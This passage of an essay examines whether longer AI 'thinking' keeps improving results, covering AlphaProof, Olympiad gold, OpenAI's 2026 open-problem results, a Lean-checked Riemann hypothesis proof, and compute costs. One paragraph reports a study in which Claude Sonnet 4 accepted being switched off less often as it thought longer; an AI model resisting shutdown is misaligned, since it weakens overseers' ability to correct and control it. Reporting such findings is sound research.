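AlphaZero could generate its own games, but AlphaProof needed a supply of problems. Google DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then spent weeks trying to prove or disprove millions of formal statements, and each verified proof became training material for its language model. Mistakes in translation probably did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement whose proof or disproof Lean can check.

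During the contest, AlphaProof also kept training on the problem it was trying to solve. It generated variations of the problem, tried to prove them and learned from its successes until it could solve the original. Rute (2024), writing on a discussion board for Lean users, passes on examples of these variations from an interview with Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind. The program might first try to prove a statement only for even numbers, rational numbers or numbers below some limit.

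This addresses a weakness of DeepSeek's training method for R1-Zero, in which the model learns nothing from a question if all its attempts fail. Easier variations provide some successes to learn from, much as self-play gives a Go program opponents at its own level. The method also makes training harder to separate from test-time compute, since the network changes while it works on a single question. Rute suspected a similar overlap in the results of DeepSeek-Prover, another Lean system. He thought it may have tried its test problems repeatedly during reinforcement learning, but allowed that this suspicion might be too cynical.

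AlphaProof solved three of the six Olympiad problems in 2024, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. One solution took minutes and others took up to three days, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

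AlphaProof is the clearest case of AlphaZero's method succeeding with a language model. It worked where Lean could check proofs exactly, as the rules of a game determine who won. But its Olympiad score doesn't show how much of the success came from search, because the program had also trained for weeks beforehand and kept training during the contest.

### Gold in ordinary prose

A year later, an experimental OpenAI model did better, writing its proofs in prose instead of a formal language. It worked on the 2025 problems for the same two sessions as the students, with no internet access or mathematical software. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, just enough for gold, according to Scientific American. Of the 630 contestants, 26 scored higher. A Google DeepMind system also scored 35.

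Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, the three researchers at the centre of the project, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that they had avoided Lean because they wanted methods that would also work outside mathematics. Wei said that informal reasoning can address much more of the world than people could ever formalise. The model thought for far longer than earlier ones and also used parallel computation, but the researchers wouldn't describe the exact techniques.

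An exact checker was therefore not necessary for Olympiad gold. OpenAI hired former medallists to grade the proofs. Three of them graded each proof and agreed on every one, but the model had no access to their grades while it worked. The interviewer asked whether this meant that informal checking could now match formal checking. Brown said he wouldn't draw that conclusion, and that he expected general models and formal tools to work better together. Comparing the two Olympiad results doesn't answer the question either, because the underlying language models were a year apart.

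Other laboratories have since reached the same standard by different methods. MiniMax's *MaxProof* reports that the company's M3 model passed the gold threshold on the 2025 problems using a learned verifier, repeated refinement and more test-time compute.

The sixth problem of 2025, again in combinatorics, counts against the claim that gains continue up to very hard problems. Hsu told Sequoia Capital that they had used a lot of compute on it, and the model responded only that it had no answer. Wei considered the problem out of reach for the best models of the time. He was even less hopeful about the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, which he called "still very far away". He based this on how long people take to solve different problems. Problems that take a student seconds had recently been a standard test for models, while an Olympiad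 problem takes about an hour and a half. Research problems take perhaps 1,500 hours, and whole fields had worked on the Millennium problems for lifetimes.

### Hundreds of open problems

In early 2026, a group of mathematicians created a test called First Proof from ten problems in their own research. The group tried the problems on models including GPT-5.2 Pro. The models confidently produced a proof for every problem, but only two proofs passed expert review, according to The Sociable, a technology news site. On these research problems, the models' confidence was a poor guide to whether a proof was correct, so experts had to read all ten.

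OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, dated 6 October 2026, announced a much larger collection of new results from an internal model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems that OpenAI had given the model. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one agent. On average, each result used about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that thinks for longer.

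About 156 of the results (42%) came with complete Lean proofs. In the first four days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research mathematics. They also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Such a mismatch is the main way that a false positive can still get past Lean. Suppose someone translates the earlier counting question into Lean but types 100 instead of 1,000. The correct answer changes from 401 to 41, and Lean will accept a correct proof that it is 41. A correct formal proof can also differ from the prose proof published with it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that found this problem in OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.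 The Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, so Lean's approval was not evidence that the written proof was correct.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) estimated how much computation was used to produce recent AI results in mathematics, based on the little information that the laboratories have released. The estimates are highly uncertain.

| Task | Problems with data | Average operations | Average cost |
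|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a solution | 9 | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ | $110 |
| Writing it in Lean | 49 | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | $940 |
| Finding the Navier–Stokes solution (listed separately) | 1 | 6.5 × 10²³ | $2.7 million |

On these estimates, writing a proof in Lean took more than eight times as much computation as finding it. Scoring a finished game of Go takes almost no computation. The separate estimates also suggest a different use of Lean. AlphaProof used it at every step of its search, whereas in many of the 2026 results the model seems to have found an argument in prose first and translated it afterwards, so that Lean checked the finished proof but didn't guide the search.

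The averages cover only successes, so they understate how much thinking it takes to solve an open problem. OpenAI's model solved roughly one problem in eleven. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, each result required about 32 hours of thinking, which costs roughly $1,200 at Binder's figure. That is still far less than the four months of full-time research that Binder estimates for an average mathematics paper.

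The best-known result in the October collection concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros in a certain vertical strip of width 1 lie on its centre line. OpenAI's model proved that none lie in the outer eighth of the strip on either side, where mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin, narrowing sliver. The proof did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take OpenAI's remark about that procedure to mean that the proof needed much more than three hours of compute.

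Mathematicians had expected a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to require new concepts. Experts who had studied the proof explained in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that it instead connected existing concepts in unexpected ways. One reason to doubt that search would help with open problems is that the model might almost never propose the decisive step. In this proof, at least, the steps were familiar and the difficulty was in combining them, which suits a model that has read most of the literature.

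### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of his letter. The letter's timeline starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result on what the letter calls a Stepanov determinant. It ends on 16 November with the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same statement about a wider family of functions.

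A week earlier, forecasters on Metaculus still expected this to happen in 2035. Anthropic had already asked Claude to prove the hypothesis earlier in 2026. Claude failed but found another new result, and Anthropic then had that result formalised in Lean.

Alpöge writes in his letter that he had the idea of combining two approaches that had worked together in a simplified setting, and that he led Claude to the right place to try this on the real problem. He says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used for an easier analogue of the Riemann hypothesis. That method uses polynomials that have the same zero many times over, and whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to these repeated zeros. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Claude's decisive idea was to imitate them with a long chain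 of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another.

This work differed from most of OpenAI's October results. The journalist Konstantin Kakaes, whose article Torres summarises, contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert guidance with OpenAI's single prompts. In search terms, Alpöge was part of the policy, because he chose which directions to try, and part of the value function, because he judged which were promising. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what a very good mathematician and a very good model can do together than of what the model would have done if left to run on its own.

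The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge published no conventional paper. A prose draft was more than 250,000 pages long, and he writes that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

No group of referees could read that much, so acceptance depended on the Lean check. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the exported proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

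The check was especially strong because people had written the formal statement beforehand, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have made the problem easier by misstating it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding the statement to Mathlib in March 2025, and specialists have examined it since.

Exact checking matters more here than it did at the Olympiad, where three medallists could read a proof and agree on whether it was correct. People announce proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong, so a checker with even a small false positive rate would accept many more wrong proofs than right ones. Without Lean, mathematicians would have had little reason to believe a 250,000-page argument that its author didn't fully understand.

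None of these accounts gives the amount of computation behind the proof, but the length of the code allows a rough lower bound. If a line averages ten tokens, writing out the final version once takes 170 million tokens. Leech and colleagues very roughly equate 1 million tokens with $100 and 20 million with $1,000. At those rates, the final text alone would cost about $8,500 to $17,000. The reasoning, failed attempts and earlier drafts must have cost more, perhaps many times more.

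### Longer thinking or better models?

In July 2023, Brown asked rhetorically what people would pay for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then a distant prospect. The proof arrived three years and four months later, so the argument that language models would level off well below famous open problems was wrong.

However, Brown's third claim is specifically that the gain from test-time compute will continue up to such problems, and a solved problem doesn't show whether longer thinking or a better model made the difference. The mathematician Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026) in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, raises a similar doubt about Alpöge's success. He says he doesn't know how much of it reflects skill and how much "access to better models and more compute", and suspects some of both.

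Long thinking was clearly part of the October results. A solved problem cost $110, more than 10,000 times the price of an ordinary answer, which Brown put at less than a cent in 2024. That increase is on the scale of AlphaGo Zero's search. A model is unlikely to produce a long research proof without intermediate reasoning, so these results strongly support the first claim, that more test-time compute helps.

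But thinking time grew much less between 2025 and 2026 than the difficulty of the problems did. OpenAI's Olympiad model had about an hour and a half per problem, and the average October result took the equivalent of three hours. These figures aren't directly comparable, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much computation the Olympiad model ran in parallel. Still, Wei estimated that a research problem takes people a thousand times longer than an Olympiad problem, and OpenAI's thinking time seems to have grown far less than that. Most of the difference must come from better models. Wei's forecast was wrong because he relied on how long people take, which turned out to be a poor guide to how long a better-trained model would need.

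OpenAI's attempt at First Proof also points to training. OpenAI researcher James Lee tried the ten problems on a model that was still in training. It solved two at first and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more of them as training continued, including two within two days of each other. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers sometimes suggested that the model retry a particular approach, and The Sociable reports that mathematicians found possible gaps in at least one of the six solutions OpenAI put forward.

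Training and thinking are also hard to separate in principle, because a reasoning model learns from its own long chains of thought. Some of the apparent improvement in the model itself comes from thinking it did during training. The gain from extra computation at the time of use therefore understates how much search has contributed overall.

The best evidence that very large budgets help is the Navier–Stokes result, which Binder estimates took about 24,000 times as much computation as the average solution. If a smaller budget would have failed, then longer thinking was still helping after a more than 10,000-fold increase in computation. The proof about the zeta function's zeros fits the same pattern, since it also seems to have needed far more than the usual three hours. But a laboratory will naturally devote more computation to its most famous targets, whether or not they need it, and a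 single success doesn't show how much less would have been enough.

Separating the two explanations requires running one fixed model on the same open problems with different budgets. The AI Security Institute's FrontierMath results come close, but they cover only a few problems, all with known answers. A much larger test could use the more than 3,600 problems that the model in OpenAI's release left unsolved. Giving the same model ten times the average budget on each would cost about $4 million at Binder's price, and a hundred times the budget about $40 million. Lean could check the new proofs, provided that people first checked the formal statements. If the share of solved problems kept rising from its present 9%, that would be direct evidence for the third claim. If it hardly moved, while the next model solved hundreds more in three hours each, the improvement would be due mainly to training.

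## Does longer thinking keep paying off on tasks that are hard to check?

Lean could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but no program can determine whether a market report is sound or a novel is good. Brown believes that thinking longer also helps with tasks like these.

### Brown's evidence from Deep Research

Researchers often ask him whether reasoning models can succeed outside mathematics and coding, where software can check the answers. His main example is Deep Research, an OpenAI tool in which a reasoning model searches the web and writes a report. He told Latent Space that there is no easy measure of the best possible report, but people use the tool and like the results, which he called "an existence proof". He said developers still need some measure of success, but it can be subjective, as long as readers can tell a good report from a mediocre one.

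Deep Research refutes the view that reasoning models work only where a program can mark the answers. But it is weak evidence about longer thinking, because it differs from an ordinary chatbot in its web access as well as in the time it takes. The growth in working times, from seconds for o1 to days or weeks for today's agents, is also weak evidence, because it shows how long people are willing to let models run but not how much the last day of work improved the results. The longest runs also depend on scaffolds, which Brown regards as a crutch that better models will make unnecessary.

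Brown himself has named several limits of longer thinking. It can't supply facts that a model never learned, and he guessed that it helps little with recognising what is in an image. He did expect it to help in GeoGuessr, a game of working out where a photograph was taken, but Epoch AI found little sign of that. He calls cost a soft barrier, and long runs slow down research. He also said that o3 was far better than o1-preview because it had become better at thinking, not because it thought radically longer, which credits training more than thinking time.

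In late 2017 Brown said he was more than 90% confident that no AI would write a thought-provoking novel within ten years. He now doubts that prediction. In The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, an interview by Francois Chaubard, he says existing models could probably write one with enough scaffolding. He thinks the main difficulty is length, since a novel takes at least 100,000 tokens. But length may not be the only difficulty, because fiction is another area where Epoch AI saw hardly any improvement from reasoning.

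In the interview, Brown also explains his 2026 proposal to report performance against compute. He says a single score made sense for GPT-2 and GPT-3, but not once models did better by reasoning step by step. He praises ARC Prize for plotting scores against cost. In his Stanford slides, he applies the same point to safety tests. Evaluators typically spend less than $100 testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, while a state could spend $10 million.

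Few such curves exist for open-ended work. Brown told Latent Space that most benchmarks pose hard problems with easily marked answers, because fuzzier tasks are harder and probably more expensive to grade. One exception is HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, on which far more computation brought almost no gain. These conversations may depend more on knowledge than on long thought, but HealthBench is the most direct test of the third claim on open-ended work.

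### What a straight line on a logarithmic axis costs

Many of the charts behind Brown's argument show scores rising in a straight line against the logarithm of computation. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes roughly the same pattern for repeated sampling, but finds no single law that covers every method. The formula for such a line is

S = a + b · log₁₀ C,

where S is the score, C is the spending, a is the score at a spending of 1, and b is the number of points that each tenfold increase adds. Suppose readers mark reports out of 100. A report that costs $1 and takes one minute of thinking gets 50 points, and b is 10.

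| Spending | Thinking time in one chain | Score | Cost of the last ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 minute | 50 | |
| $10 | 10 minutes | 60 | $9 |
| $100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 70 | $90 |
| $1,000 | about 17 hours | 80 | $900 |
| $10,000 | about 7 days | 90 | $9,000 |

Each ten points cost ten times as much as the ten before, and the last ten add more than six days of waiting. The line also has to end at $100,000, where the report would score a perfect 100. Real curves usually flatten before that, as they did for fixed networks in Hex. *s1* (2025), the paper on the small reasoning model s1-32B, reports that gains from the methods tested eventually levelled off or the methods ran into other limits, such as how much text the model can handle at once.

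Whether the last ten points are worth $9,000 depends on the task. A laboratory with an open problem in mathematics may gladly pay, and it can use Lean to check whether the attempt succeeded. A company that orders the $10,000 report instead of the $1,000 one needs a reader who can tell that it is better.

Prices also fall quickly. Brown's slides suggest that a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year, a 10,000-fold drop that spans the whole range of the table. Figures for computer use, such as filling in online forms, show a smaller change in the same direction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Brown sees expensive runs as an early look at what cheap models will soon do. But the same trend gives customers who can wait a reason not to pay for those runs. Their later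 saving comes from better models and cheaper computing, not from longer thinking.

### One long chain or many agents

Few people can wait a week for an answer, so developers also run several chains of reasoning at once. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes three approaches. Parallel methods produce several independent answers, sequential methods refine one answer step by step, and internal methods let a model such as o1 think longer on harder tasks.

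In mathematics, generating several short chains of reasoning and taking a vote on their answers can finish sooner than generating one long chain, though it uses more tokens. A program can't count votes this way for reports, because no two are the same. Instead, a judge can pick the best report, or a coordinating agent can divide up the work and merge the parts.

Dividing the work saves time only on the parts that don't depend on each other. If a share s of the job has to happen in order, N agents need

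s + (1 − s)/N

of the time that one agent would take. With s at one fifth, ten agents need 28% of the time, and no number of agents can get below 20%. The agents also repeat some of the work. Suppose the job takes 200,000 tokens of thinking and each agent first has to read 20,000 tokens of background. One agent uses 220,000 tokens and ten use 400,000, so the job finishes about 3.6 times sooner and uses 1.8 times as many tokens. Merging adds more, especially if two agents have made incompatible assumptions.

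Brown expects groups of agents to do much more than save time. He told Latent Space that people today are anatomically the same as cavemen, and he attributed the difference between them to billions of humans cooperating and competing over thousands of years. He thinks AI systems that did the same could go far beyond what any one of them can do now. He was leading OpenAI's multi-agent team at the time but declined to describe its methods.

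Chaubard objected that a model that has only ever seen bubble sort, a slow way to sort a list, will not think its way to the much faster merge sort, whether one agent is working on it or a billion. Brown agreed that it probably wouldn't if it had seen nothing else, and said this is why developers train on varied data. He argued that as long as the chance of finding merge sort is above zero, some attempt will eventually find it, and anyone can see that the list was sorted faster. He compared this to people banging rocks together until they noticed a fire. Both discoveries are easy to recognise, so they support his case for mathematics and engineering, but they don't show what a billion agents would gain on a question where a good answer looks much like a bad one.

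### Longer chains that end in worse answers

Longer thinking wastes money once answers stop improving, and it can also make them worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to find out when it does. They tested nine reasoning models: three Claude models from Anthropic, three o-series models from OpenAI, DeepSeek's R1 and two Qwen models.

In the simplest task, the model reads that it has, say, an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant statements about probability, and has to count the fruits. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no thinking, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as its chain of thought grew. When the irrelevant material was Python code, accuracy fell to about 80%. The models often considered the simple answer, then returned to the distracting details and tried to use them.

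In one variant, the question resembles a famous puzzle. One example gives the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The models recognised the birthday paradox and applied its solution, although the answer was one room.

Gema and colleagues first varied the length of thinking by asking for more or less of it, through a token budget or a built-in effort setting. They also let the model answer each question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. The second method produced the largest drop, with R1's accuracy falling from 70% to 30% when there were five distractors. But a model that has made a mistake may write more as it tries to recover, so the mistake could be causing the extra length. Asking for more thinking is closer to a true experiment, and R1 showed no such drop under that method. Opus 4 got worse under both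 methods, so its result is more convincing than R1's.

Logic puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out which person has which job, house and so on, showed a similar contrast. When the models chose how long to think, longer answers to the same puzzle were less accurate for Opus 4, o3 and R1. When Gema and colleagues set the thinking budget, Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as the budget grew, and o3's results were mostly too noisy to show a trend.

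In another task, closer to ordinary judgement, models had to predict a student's grades from habits such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study hours were by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. With no thinking, Opus 4 weighted them fairly well, but as it thought longer it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. It had no way of checking a guess, so thinking longer gave it more time to develop a plausible but wrong explanation. Showing it 8 or 16 other students with their real grades largely fixed the problem by giving it information from outside its chain of thought.

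Longer thinking also changed answers to some questions that have no agreed grading standard. On questions about whether it would accept being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 60% of the time with little thinking and 47% with a lot. o3's rate rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. Trends on most of the other safety questions in the study were flat or noisy.

These experiments show that more thinking can hurt, but not that it usually does. Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to expose failures, and on standard arithmetic tests, models of the same kind stayed accurate as they thought for longer. The models are also from 2025.

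### More effort on easy questions in 2026

A Google team has since varied the effort settings of much newer models, though on different tasks. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept only those that at least one model had got wrong. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the main score is the chance that a model answers all four correctly four times each. A single mistake in the sixteen answers fails the family, so small differences in accuracy become large differences in score.

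They ran 21 models at both low and high effort. The table shows five of them, with the low-effort figure first. Companies count thinking tokens differently, so the counts can be compared only between models from the same company.

| Model | Average thinking tokens | Mathematics and symbol tasks | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14 → 204 | 57.2% → 98.3% | 83.7% → 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 29 → 6,616 | 55.1% → 97.5% | 66.8% → 69.9% |
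| Claude Fable 5.2 | 125 → 2,951 | 77.7% → 83.3% | 58.3% → 62.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 787 → 9,852 | 95.8% → 97.5% | 81.8% → 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 601 → 13,775 | 85.5% → 93.3% | 62.1% → 47.9% |

More effort raised the mathematics score of all 21 models, but it lowered the vision score of ten. Most of those drops are small enough to be due to chance. Hydrogen's 14-point drop is the largest, but singling out the worst of 21 results exaggerates the effect. It is safer to conclude that extra thinking does very little for vision. Across the 18 main models, it added 1.9 points on counting objects in pictures, compared with 28.5 points on tasks with strict instructions.

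Even where thinking helps, the early thinking helps most. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% overall with no thinking, 36.6% with about 1,000 tokens of thinking and 44.7% with about 3,500.

The vision results fit Brown's guess about images, and his idea of a gap between generating and verifying may explain them. An examiner with the answer key can grade the mug question instantly, but the model has no easier way to check its count than to count again. If it missed a mug behind another one, it will probably miss it again, and writing more text doesn't improve its view of the picture. Whether longer thinking helps therefore depends on how well the model can check its own answer, not on how easily an examiner can.

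Kelly and colleagues also classified the wrong answers at the highest effort setting. About 73% were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting or misjudging a direction. In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question and overlooked the changed detail, much as the 2025 models did with the birthday puzzle. Because this breakdown covers only one effort setting, the effect of extra thinking has to be judged from the comparison between settings.

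### Reports, plans and other real work

Epoch AI has tested models on work its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that in a second round in November, with newer models, none of six models met the standard for an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

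The weaknesses Hong describes in the models include relying on their first attempts and preferring their own output to better work by people. A model that relies on its first attempt will not use a larger thinking budget to look for another idea. If it does write several drafts, its bias towards its own work makes it bad at assessing whether they are good enough. The test compares models with people and with each other, but not one model at several budgets, so it can't show how much more thinking time would have helped.

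According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR found fast progress on tasks that software can check and weaker results on tasks that need judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths estimated from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times longer than the task lengths in OpenAI's own work and 41 times longer than those in Google's.

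Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They accept that AI will transform society, but expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve. One reason to expect such a gap is that training rewards are much easier to produce where software can check the answers.

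The best evidence against a growing gap comes from Epoch AI's own scores. If its two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model went from 65% to 82% with a single new release, on work that people had to grade by hand. OpenAI's best model stayed at 65%, so the progress wasn't general. There are also individual reports of success. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, relays the writer Ethan Mollick's account of having Fable 5.2 carry out original academic research, which he found interesting and useful. OpenAI says it now has an automated research intern that can do work that would take a skilled researcher several days, though according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the tasks are well defined and people direct the work.

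This progress shows that open-ended work is within reach of language models, which was also Brown's point about Deep Research. But the progress came with new models, and none of these results separates the effect of longer thinking from that of better training. If developers found better ways to train judgement, the performance gap between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are hard to check could close even if extra thinking still helped little. The gap could also stay open while longer thinking helped, if models gained equally on both kinds of task.
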